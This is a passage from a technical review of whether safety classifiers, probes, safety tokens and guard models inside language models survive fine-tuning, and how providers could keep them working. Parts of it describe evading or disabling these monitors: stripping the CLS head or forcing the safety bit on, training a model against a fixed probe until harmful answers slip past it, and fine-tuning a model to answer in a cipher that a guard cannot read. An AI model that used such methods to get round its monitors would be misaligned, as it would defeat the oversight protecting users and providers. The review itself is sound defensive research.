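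The module is a bottleneck because the classifier can influence the answer only through these few bits. One value of s applies to the whole answer. It comes from either z₀ at the prompt's last token or the average over all the prompt's tokens. An operator can also set s by hand.

The researchers describe u as carrying the meaning needed for the answer, but they draw it at random during generation, so it cannot contain anything about the request. In their test, changing u altered the wording of health tips, but the answer to "What is the capital of France?" was the same every time. The content of the request must therefore reach the upper half through the lower half's hidden states.

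Training has two stages. In the first, the original model stays frozen while the encoder and the first linear layer learn to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them everyday instructions and half harmful requests. In the second, those parts and the lower half of the model are frozen, while the read-out, the attention block and a LoRA adapter on the upper half learn to follow the safety bit, s, from contrastive pairs. Each of 9,000 harmless prompts appears twice, once with s = 1 and a helpful answer, and once with s = 0 and a stock refusal. Because the prompt is the same both times, the model has to use s to determine which response to give.

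This worked when the researchers set the bit by hand. On XSTest, the model refused every prompt with s = 0. With s = 1, it answered 95.2% of the safe prompts and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%. The bit therefore adds a switch on top of the diffuse safety training and leaves that training in place.

When the model set the bit itself, attack success averaged about 2% over three sets of harmful questions and four prompting styles, compared with 24% for the original model and 16.6% for a version fine-tuned only on the helpful answers. The main exception to the low rate was one question set with an added suffix, where around 20% of attacks succeeded. Neither baseline was trained on the harmful prompts or the refusals, so the experiment doesn't show that a safety bit works better than diffuse training on the same safety data.

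The drawbacks were large. The model answered only about 32% of XSTest's tricky safe prompts, refusing, for example, to explain how to kill a Python process. But the classifier had separated safe from unsafe prompts perfectly on held-out data from its own training sources, so it may have learned surface differences between those sources. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 36.1% to 24.0%. The version trained only on helpful answers scored 33.6%, which suggests that most of the loss came from the new module or the refusal training rather than the choice of helpful data.

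### Evidence from similar tokens

All these tests concern hostile prompts. Neither Li and Kim's preprint nor Feng and colleagues' work tests what happens when a customer fine-tunes the finished model. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026), a later paper that cites the CLS method, does not test this either. It trains a model to write a short hidden plan before each answer, with a threat label and a choice to answer or refuse. Rewarding a safe answer only when the plan was correct cut attack success for Qwen2.5 3B from 24.0% to 11.6%, but the paper assumes an attacker who cannot change the weights or the training data.

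The closest published experiment, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text in which a special token, inserted at 5% of positions, marks harmful passages. During generation, a search method tracks several possible continuations and at each step discards the half most likely to produce the token next. After instruction tuning and then harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against a model that had learned the token in pretraining and about 30% of the time against one that had learned it only in instruction tuning.

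The timing of the tag probably explains only part of this gap. The 8% model also seems to have been trained on the rest of the team's safer pretraining data, including rewritten harmful passages, refusals and moral lessons. Without the tag, that data led to a 20.0% attack success rate after the same fine-tuning, compared with 38.8% for raw data. If the 8% model did use that data, the tag lowered the rate by about 12 points when learned early and about 9 when learned late, and the early tag stopped a much larger share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

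In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared introducing the tag and the safer data at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it and after 60%. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the tag-based search was safest when the tag had been there from the beginning. A linear probe on the pretrained models also separated safe from harmful text best in that case. Starting earlier also means training on more tagged examples, so the number of examples may matter as much as the timing.

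Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, train a model to raise the probability of a "red flag" token whenever its answer becomes harmful, while changing the rest of its output as little as possible. The provider monitors this probability and blocks the answer if it crosses a threshold. To test the method against harmful fine-tuning, the researchers stored this training for Llama 3.2 3B in a LoRA adapter, fine-tuned the original model on about 100 harmful examples as an attacker might, and then added the adapter to the fine-tuned model.

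The adapter could still detect harmful answers in the altered model. A version trained to produce the flag only at the start of the answer did much worse, which fits the finding that fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most. Adding the adapter after harmless training on GSM8K left accuracy about the same (62.2%, compared with 61.0% without it). The detection result is encouraging evidence about input drift, because a saved component kept working after the model around it changed. It does not show that the flag would survive if it were already in the model during the attack, when fine-tuning could overwrite it.

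The "safety tokens" that Wang and colleagues hold steady during fine-tuning are ordinary refusal words, so their results do not apply to an added token.

### Where the task's gradients go

The architecture of each design suggests how ordinary fine-tuning would affect it, though no experiment has confirmed the inferences that follow.

Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes a CLS model on its harmless dialogues with L_sft alone. The head's weights affect only L_cls, which is not part of this loss, so their gradient is exactly zero. Fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to overwrite the head, though its weights may shrink a little if the optimiser uses weight decay.

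Input drift is a more serious risk. CLS passes through the same layers as every other token, so any change to those layers can change its hidden state. The response tokens also attend to CLS at each layer, so the task loss sends gradients into CLS's hidden states and its starting vector. (The last layer's output gets no such direct gradient, because only the head uses it.) Training can then make CLS store information useful for customer service. The dialogues contain no malicious requests, so nothing in the loss keeps CLS's hidden states for malicious and benign requests apart.

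Using the pretraining mask during fine-tuning would close the direct route, but the shared layers would still change. Putting L_cls back into the loss could make things worse if the provider used only the customer's data. Every label would be benign, so the head could reduce its loss by classifying everything as benign. To prevent this, the provider would have to mix in malicious requests.

Tokens in the vocabulary, such as the harmfulness tag and the red flag, are more exposed to fine-tuning than a separate head. At each position, next-token training lowers the score of every wrong token in proportion to its current probability. A good flag has almost no probability on harmless text, so harmless data should barely affect it. On harmful data the flag's probability is high, but the data never contains the flag, so each example trains the model to stop producing it.

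Safe Transformer is better protected against drift because it computes its safety bit halfway through the network. If the provider freezes the lower half, the encoder and the first linear layer, as in the second training stage, a given prompt will always produce the same bit. If those parts stay trainable, the task loss can change them. The sharp threshold at z₀ = 0 has no useful gradient, but the training method passes an approximate one through it. Fine-tuning on full answers would then push the classifier towards s = 1.

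Even with the correct bit, the upper half may refuse less often after fine-tuning. Suppose the probability of a refusal is σ(a + bs), where s is the bit, a = 4 and b = −8. The model refuses 98.2% of the time when s = 0 and 1.8% when s = 1. Fine-tuning on helpful answers with s = 1 throughout gives a and b the same gradient, so lowering their sum from −4 to −6 moves a to 3 and b to −9. The refusal rate at s = 0 falls to 95.3%, although no fine-tuning example had s = 0.

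This effect is weak, because the model already gives helpful answers when s = 1 and has little left to learn. Mistaken flags are a bigger danger. If the provider lets the classifier set the bit during fine-tuning, it will assign s = 0 to some harmless questions about medicines that have full answers. In this example, each wrongly flagged question pulls on *a* about 55 times as hard as a correctly flagged one (0.982 against 0.018). If 2% of the dialogues are wrongly flagged, they contribute slightly more than half of the total pull. A classifier that over-refuses as much as Safe Transformer's could therefore teach the upper half to ignore the bit.

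Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measured this kind of bypass using a component that suppressed refusals instead of enforcing them. They edited the weights of five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Full fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset containing roughly 0.1% refusals then raised the rate to 61%, but undid only about 0.4% of the edit. In a separate reinforcement learning run, where the pressure to refuse was much weaker, the rate stayed at 7%. The two runs used different data and settings, so they do not isolate the effect of the training method. The results show that a model can recover a behaviour while the weight edit meant to block it stays almost intact, and they fit the idea that bypass depends on how strongly the training data favours the blocked behaviour.

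### What a provider would have to freeze

To protect the CLS judgement completely, the provider would have to freeze the head, the token's starting vector and every layer, because the head uses the last layer's output. The customer would then have nothing to train. With LoRA, the provider could instead compute CLS with the customer's adapter switched off. But CLS depends on the hidden states of the request and the recent answer, so the provider would have to process those tokens a second time without the adapter. This would effectively be a guard model that shares its stored weights with the chat model, and the extra processing would remove much of the method's advantage of low overhead.

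Safe Transformer needs less freezing because its classifier depends only on the lower half of the model. The customer can train the upper half without changing the bit, although some tasks may need changes to the lower half. Freezing the upper half as well would prevent bypass but leave nothing to train. It might be better to continue the contrastive training, pairing each of the customer's prompts with its real answer when s = 1 and with a refusal when s = 0. This would double the number of examples but require no harmful data.

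| Failure | CLS | Safety bit |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Freeze the head and the token's vector | Freeze the encoder and the first linear layer |
| Input drift | Freeze all layers, or compute CLS without the customer's adapter | Freeze the lower half |
| Bypass | Stop the answer with code | Keep training on contrastive pairs, or return a fixed refusal with code |
| Removal | Keep the weights and code on the provider's servers | Keep the weights and code on the provider's servers |

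Code can prevent bypass in both designs. The CLS system already inserts a phrase that partly prevents it. This may be enough after harmless fine-tuning, since a forced apology prevented nearly all harmful answers from Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama. But a customer with harmful data could train the model to follow the phrase with a full answer, so ending the response right after the phrase would be safer. Safe Transformer would lose little from the same change, because its refusals are already stock sentences.

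Anyone who holds the weights can easily disable these safeguards by leaving out CLS and the code that inserts the refusal, or by setting s = 1 for every prompt. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say a deployed system would need to control access to the bit. With s = 1, their model still refused 39.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but those refusals come from its original diffuse safety training, which fine-tuning can erode.

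## Classifier heads that read hidden states

A classification token only works in a model trained to use it, but a developer can fit a classifier head to the hidden states of a finished model without changing the model's weights. As with the CLS head, ordinary fine-tuning does not overwrite this head, and code that stops flagged answers prevents bypass, although someone who holds the weights can still leave the head out. The remaining risk is input drift, which researchers have measured more directly for heads than for any other safety component.

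### How drift affects a fixed head

A linear probe computes s = σ(w·h + b) from a hidden state h. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the text when w·h + b is above zero, so w·h + b can serve as its score. The only property of h that affects the score is how far h lies along the direction w.

Suppose w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Harmful requests produce hidden states centred on (1.5, 0) and harmless ones produce states centred on (−1.5, 0), both with a spread of 1 in every direction. Fine-tuning then rotates the line between the two centres by an angle θ. The harmful centre moves to (1.5 cos θ, 1.5 sin θ), which is (1.30, 0.75) for a rotation of 30°. The centres are still 3 apart, but along w they are only 3 cos θ = 2.60 apart. For two bell-shaped groups a distance d apart, with a spread of 1,

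AUC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Fine-tuning can also shift both groups in the same direction. The effects on this probe are:

| Change | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | AUC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| Rotation by 30° | 1.30 | −1.30 | 0.97 | 90% | 10% |
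| Rotation by 60° | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.86 | 77% | 23% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Shift of 1.5 against w | 0 | −3.00 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.1% |

Moderate rotation does little harm, because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. A shift leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the probe miss half of the harmful requests. In every row, a new probe fitted to the changed hidden states would again reach an AUC of 0.98. So the signal can survive fine-tuning completely even when the old probe can no longer read it.

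### A probe on re-inserted header tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest published comparison between a classifier head and safety training spread through a model. Chat models mark the start of each answer with a few fixed template tokens, called the assistant header. The method pauses an answer at intervals and inserts the header again, as if a new answer were about to begin. A linear probe then reads the hidden state at one of the header tokens in a middle layer. If the probe classifies the answer as harmful, code stops it. Otherwise, the system discards the inserted tokens and the answer continues.

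The researchers trained the probe on harmless conversations from two public collections and on harmful answers from a GPT model that they had fine-tuned to comply with any request. Sampling each answer every 25 tokens gave them 600,000 training examples. On held-out examples, the probes were over 99.5% accurate across several families of models. Probes that read the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse than those that read the header. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusal training makes the header a natural place for evidence of harm to accumulate, since refusals normally start right after it.

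Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because the system reuses its computation for the earlier tokens. A guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer. On Gemma 2 9B, the probe flagged 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts and at most 1.8% of the questions in any of seven ordinary benchmarks.

To test fine-tuning, the researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, on either Alpaca or harmful answers. At several points in training, they started the model partway through a harmful answer and recorded whether the system stopped. They compared the probe with diffuse safety training, using a model trained by Qi and colleagues' method to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. When started 100 tokens into the answer, that model refused 90% of the time before fine-tuning and 10% after 50 steps on Alpaca. The probe on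 Gemma 2 9B still stopped more than 99% of the answers after 1,000 steps. After training on harmful answers, the probe stopped about 90% on Gemma 2 and about 100% on Llama 2 7B.

This is strong evidence that a classifier head can survive fine-tuning better than safety training spread through the model, but the comparison was uneven. The probe had far more safety data. The model it was compared with had learned to refuse within roughly the first hundred tokens of a harmful answer, so the test was at the edge of what its training covered. That model also had to write a refusal, while the probe's score only had to cross a threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms on the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning had raised all the probe's scores, the probe would have kept catching harmful answers but also stopped more harmless ones.

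The probe did worse when the fine-tuned models wrote their own answers to hostile prompts. On Gemma 2, 2% of such prompts got past the probe before fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, one kind of hostile prompt got past it 34% of the time at 100 steps, 50% at 500 and 44% at 1,000. On Llama 2, no kind got past it more than 18% of the time. Oddly, training Gemma 2 on harmful answers did less damage, and the same kind of prompt never got past the probe more than 20% of the time.

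The scoring may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the probe did not flag the answer, even if the answer was harmless. A model trained on Alpaca may give more answers that a correct probe should not flag, while a model trained on harmful answers gives answers that are obvious to detect. Some of the failures could also be real and caused by input drift. When the researchers switched the adapter off while processing the header, the 50% rate fell to 38%, but the rate for another kind of prompt rose from 18% to 36%. Switching it off made almost no difference in the test where the harmful answer had already begun.

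### Old probes after routine updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested many more combinations and found that old probes often deteriorate. The benchmark covers Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each probe reads the prompt's final token at one of six layers and detects one of four things: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted each probe five times on different subsets of the data, then applied it unchanged to versions of the model produced by twelve kinds of update. This gave 2,520 cases rather than the full 2,880 because some quantized versions of Gemma did not exist.

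Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantized model. The results were:

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
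| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the provider served the model. No type of quantization caused a large drop in more than 3.3% of cases. Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is designed to preserve what each layer computes, and therefore the hidden states.

How badly a probe fared also depended on what it detected. Duan's figures for the four probes combine all the updates, including the harmless quantization ones. Because quantization caused only 16 large drops in total, it is possible to work out the approximate rates for fine-tuning alone. The last column gives the drop in AUC that a rotation of 45° would cause under the formula above:

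| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Large drop, all updates | Large drop, fine-tuning only | Drop from a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% | 0.08 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% | 0.07 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 28–31% | 0.05 |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% | 0.03 |

The probe for harmful requests, which matters most here, deteriorated in about half of the fine-tuning cases. Of the four probes, those that separated the two classes better before fine-tuning deteriorated less often. A rotation that pushes a weaker probe past the 0.05 threshold can leave a probe with a wide margin within it.

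The margin is unlikely to be the only cause. Duan suggests that detecting personal information depends on small surface details, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, and that fine-tuning can easily displace the directions that carry them. Some of the adapters also trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which may have contributed. But the refusal probe stayed fairly stable after training on refusals, so training on a related task does not always ruin a probe.

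### Repairing a head without labels

Duan then fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had moved the signal without destroying it.

Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, but Duan also found a repair that doesn't. The provider runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models and records each prompt's old hidden state, h, and new one, h′, at the layer the probe reads. The provider then fits a map A so that Ah′ is close to h, and gives Ah′ to the old probe. In the two-number example, if every hidden state had rotated by 30°, A would rotate it back, and the harmful centre would return from (1.30, 0.75) to (1.5, 0). The same map works for every probe at that layer because A doesn't depend on what a probe detects.

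Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The criterion for repair was lenient, requiring a probe only to regain half of its lost AUC or rise above 0.70, but most probes did much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Probes for harmful requests reached at least 0.954, compared with 0.951 originally. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that h and h′ came from different prompts, realignment made the probes much worse, which confirms that it relies on a real correspondence between the two models.

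The repair requires the original model, or at least its saved hidden states for the alignment prompts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a probe that needs neither once it is in place. Its inputs are the angles between a text's hidden states and those of several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. After an update, the provider runs the anchors through the new model and computes the angles again. Rotating every vector about the origin leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the probe should be immune to this kind of drift. A shift changes the angles, so the protection may be only partial. These probes held up better than ordinary ones after model updates, but they were slightly less accurate initially, with an AUC of 0.949 on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges, compared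 with 0.965 for ordinary probes.

### Large rotations with little loss

The amount of rotation is a poor guide to how much accuracy a probe loses. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. He then applied them unchanged to the developer's own chat version of each model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 examples, far more training than a typical customer would do.

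Tsatsos defined the safety direction as the line from the average hidden state for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. This direction rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet on prompt types the probes had not seen, their AUC, which started between 0.878 and 0.931, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

For the reasoning models, the cosine rule predicts that the old probe will keep 82% to 86% of the separation available to a new one, but it kept 88% to 98%. The rule assumes that the probe's w points along the original safety direction. A fitted w usually points elsewhere, and movement at right angles to w doesn't affect the score. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to w. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated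 by similar amounts.

These results look more encouraging than Duan's, but they agree with Duan's most similar test, a refusal probe that also used XSTest and had a large drop in no more than 12% of fine-tuning cases. Tsatsos did not test probes for personal information, which failed most often in Duan's benchmark.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) provides weaker support from models that fine-tuning had made harmful. Probes for harmful behaviour, fitted to one fine-tuned model and tested on another, did better than chance in all 30 pairings, although a probe can do better than chance and still be far too inaccurate to use.

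Such probes may partly detect alarming language. Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes on the four base models. A model should easily keep representing vocabulary after fine-tuning, so a probe that relies on vocabulary may be durable without being very good at recognising harm.

### The threshold can fail before the ranking does

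A head can keep a high AUC and still miss harmful requests if its old threshold no longer fits. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples, which removed nearly all of their refusals. They then applied probes from the original models to the same prompts as before. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and random seed, the AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. Accuracy at the original threshold ranged from 50% to 95% and was at most 60% in 49 of the combinations.

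The scores had shifted, as in the last row of the first table. The further the average score had moved, the lower the accuracy tended to be (rank correlation −0.80). Lee and colleagues tried to correct the threshold using only harmless prompts, which are easy for a provider to collect. Accuracy then ranged from 45% to 97% on a test set of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would have scored 67%, so the correction works well in some cases and very badly in others.

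They also found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in pretrained models that had never had safety training (AUC 0.907 to 0.944) as in the safety-trained versions (0.946 to 0.976). The distinction therefore comes mainly from pretraining, which is one reason the signal lasts. Fine-tuning can undo the safety training that turned the distinction into refusals while leaving the distinction itself in place.

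Thresholds moved in Tsatsos's experiments too. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models, even though the AUC had barely changed. A provider that watched only the AUC would miss the increase in blocked harmless requests.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared each probe's false-alarm rate with its target after 25, 100 and 400 steps of LoRA training. The results did not support the prediction that the excess over the target would keep growing with more training. If the damage did grow steadily, a provider could skip the checks after short runs.

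### Training a model against its probe

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a probe's input as a side effect. A harder test is to train the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this to see whether probes could teach safe behaviour, using Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote answers, a probe scored their hidden states, and a LoRA update pushed the scores towards the harmless side. A second term in the loss kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

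When the probe stayed fixed, the model learned to evade it. The probe's loss fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful, with an average score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A new linear probe could still separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

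When the researchers updated the probe after every step, evasion stopped working and the answers became much less harmful. The probe's direction turned by as much as 90° during training, which under the cosine rule would reduce the original probe to chance performance. New probes fitted after training still reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness. In a parallel experiment on honesty with Qwen3 14B, new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99.

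These scores show that the trained models still distinguished harmful texts from harmless ones when reading them. But the texts came from a public dataset, so the scores don't establish that a new probe would catch harmful text written by the trained model itself. In one example, the model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe for a "bomb dish", and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

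The pharmacy chain's fine-tuning would not train the model to evade a head, because the fine-tuning loss does not include the head's score. A hostile customer could add that score if the service allowed custom loss functions and the customer had a copy of the head. Keeping the head private on the provider's servers would make the attack harder, though a customer might be able to train a similar probe and fine-tune the model to evade that instead.

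### Why some heads survive and others fail

The studies largely agree once the fate of the signal is separated from the fate of the old head:

| Study | Training after fitting the head | Old head | New or realigned head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LoRA on Alpaca or harmful answers | Stops 90% to 100% of prepared harmful answers, but misses up to half of one kind of hostile prompt | Not tested |
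| Duan | LoRA and QLoRA on several tasks | AUC falls by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases | Recovers nearly all of the loss |
| Tsatsos | Distillation or chat training | AUC barely changes, but false alarms rise | As good as before, or slightly better |
| Lee and colleagues | LoRA on 100 harmful examples | AUC mostly high, but the threshold often fails | Resetting the threshold gives mixed results |
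| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | LoRA to lower the probe's score | Evaded | Nearly as good as before |

No study in the table found that fine-tuning had erased the signal. But the old head did much better in Zhang and colleagues' main test than in Duan's benchmark, and that difference needs explaining.

The size of the margin probably explains much of this difference. Zhang and colleagues' probe read the hidden state after the model had processed many tokens of openly harmful text. It was over 99.5% accurate, which under the bell-curve assumption puts its two groups about 5.2 standard deviations apart. Duan's probe for harmful requests read only the request, and its AUC of 0.946 corresponds to a distance of 2.3. A 45° rotation would lower the first probe's AUC by only 0.005 but the second's by 0.07. The same amount of drift could therefore leave one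 head's AUC almost unchanged and lower the other's as much as the large drops Duan found.

Token position matters for the same reason, though reading the answer isn't enough by itself. When Duan moved the probes from the prompt to the response in 12 cases, the AUC loss grew from 0.030 to 0.082. The header token may hold a more stable summary of the text than ordinary response tokens. That would be somewhat surprising, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from the header, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the first few words most. Reading a middle layer may avoid this problem if those changes happen mainly in later layers, as Guo and colleagues' logit-lens results suggest.

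Zhang and colleagues also used a low learning rate. Developers often train LoRA adapters with rates ten or more times as high, which would probably move the hidden states further. Zhang's rate was still high enough to destroy most of the refusals produced by diffuse safety training within 50 steps, so the probe's success was not simply a result of the model failing to learn. Duan does not report a learning rate, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two results the learning rate explains. Running the header probe and Duan's probes on the same adapters, at several learning rates, would settle this.

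### Maintaining a head after each fine-tuning run

A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can recheck a head after every job. It can run the labelled prompts it already used to fit the head through the customer's model, then measure how many harmful prompts the head catches at the current threshold and how many harmless ones it flags. If necessary, it can realign the head or fit a new one. The same procedure would work for larger networks that read hidden states.

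If the provider hosts too many models to check, it can start with the heads most likely to have failed. Duan trained a model to predict the damage from facts available before the update, such as the type of fine-tuning, the layer and the head's original accuracy. When only 30% of cases could be checked, choosing them by its predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than simpler methods did.

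Safety training spread through a model is harder to repair. The provider would have to retrain the customer's model on refusals, which would change the weights the customer has just paid to adjust and might make the model worse at its task. Fitting a new head leaves those weights unchanged, so the pharmacy chain's assistant would give the same answers as before to every request the head lets through.

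## Safety networks beside the model, and parts added back after fine-tuning

Like a classifier head, other separate components depend on the main model, but to different degrees. A guard model needs only the main model's text. A side network is a small network that runs in parallel with the main model and reads its hidden states at many layers. A patch is the most dependent, because it changes the main model's hidden states or weights and relies on that model to write the safe answer.

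| Design | Overwriting | Input drift | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Only if someone fine-tunes the guard | Hidden states cannot drift, but the text may be of a new kind | Only through text that the guard fails to recognise |
| Side network that flags text | No, if frozen | Yes | No, if code blocks flagged text |
| Side network that adjusts the answer | No, if frozen | Yes | Yes, if the main model still influences the answer |
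| Patch | Yes, in the next fine-tuning run | Yes | Yes |

All four designs are open to removal by someone who holds the weights.

### Guard models and unfamiliar text

Fine-tuning the main model does not affect how a guard model scores a given text, but it can change the kind of text the guard receives, as happened when the fine-tuned Qwen model gave single-letter answers. A customer with harmful data could get past the guard by training the main model to answer in a cipher that the guard cannot decode. Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy guards generally lose on the outputs of fine-tuned models.

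The closest 2026 evidence comes from *DataShield*, which reports that guards such as Llama Guard fail to detect the harmless-looking training examples that erode a model's safety. Providers therefore cannot rely on a guard to screen customers' data for this risk. But those examples contain nothing harmful to detect, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether a guard would catch a harmful answer.

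Companies may also fine-tune the guard, perhaps to teach it about prescription fraud. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples and then gave each one 20 harmful prompts. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard 3's rose from 5% to 15%. In a larger test, WildGuard answered 17.1% of harmful requests harmfully after fine-tuning, up from 9.2% before.

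These tests treat the guards as chatbots, although their job is to label text. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's replies counted as neither refusal nor compliance. The results show that the guards' behaviour changed, but not how many harmful requests they would now miss. Granite Guardian's collapse could also be due to a failed training run, because the distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero. Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, whereas a company adapting a guard would more likely use labelled examples. A provider that fine-tunes its guard should still retest it, though leaving the guard frozen avoids the problem.

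### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released on November 9, that share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

When Anthropic released the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it described Fable's classifiers as "separate AI systems". The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. It is unclear from the description whether the classifiers read only text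 or also the main model's hidden states.

Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and planned a programme for biologists that would lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards. It can make these changes without retraining because the underlying model is the same. In tests without attempts at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

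Only part of the model's safety is separate, however. Anthropic expected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to have similarly low levels of misbehaviour, such as deception, because they share a model. The two products are good evidence that a company can keep safeguards against particular kinds of misuse separate from the model, but they are not evidence about fine-tuning, because they do not differ in their fine-tuning.

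### Apple's side network as a guardrail

A guard as large as the main model roughly doubles the computation. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reduces the extra computation by reusing what the main model has already computed. Its most accurate design is a smaller copy of the main model, with hidden states one-sixteenth as wide. Each layer of the copy also takes the main model's hidden states as input but sends nothing back, so the main model's computation stays the same. The copy is trained first to imitate the main model's outputs and then to classify text.

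The researchers compared it with a linear probe and with two guards that read only text, one about as small as the side network and the other as large as the main model. The AUCs were:

| Classifier | Harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5 7B | Errors in summaries, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful requests, Mistral 7B | Harmful answers, Mistral 7B | Errors in summaries, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
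| Small guard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Side network | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Full-size guard | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, the side network added 0.77% to the computation for a 500-token text. It added about 5% to the running time, though the researchers had not optimised their code for speed.

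Access to the hidden states helps a lot in finding factual errors in summaries. For detecting harmful requests and answers, the small guard scores only 0.03 lower in the table, and it doesn't rely on the main model's hidden states, which fine-tuning could shift. A provider that expects heavy fine-tuning might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy.

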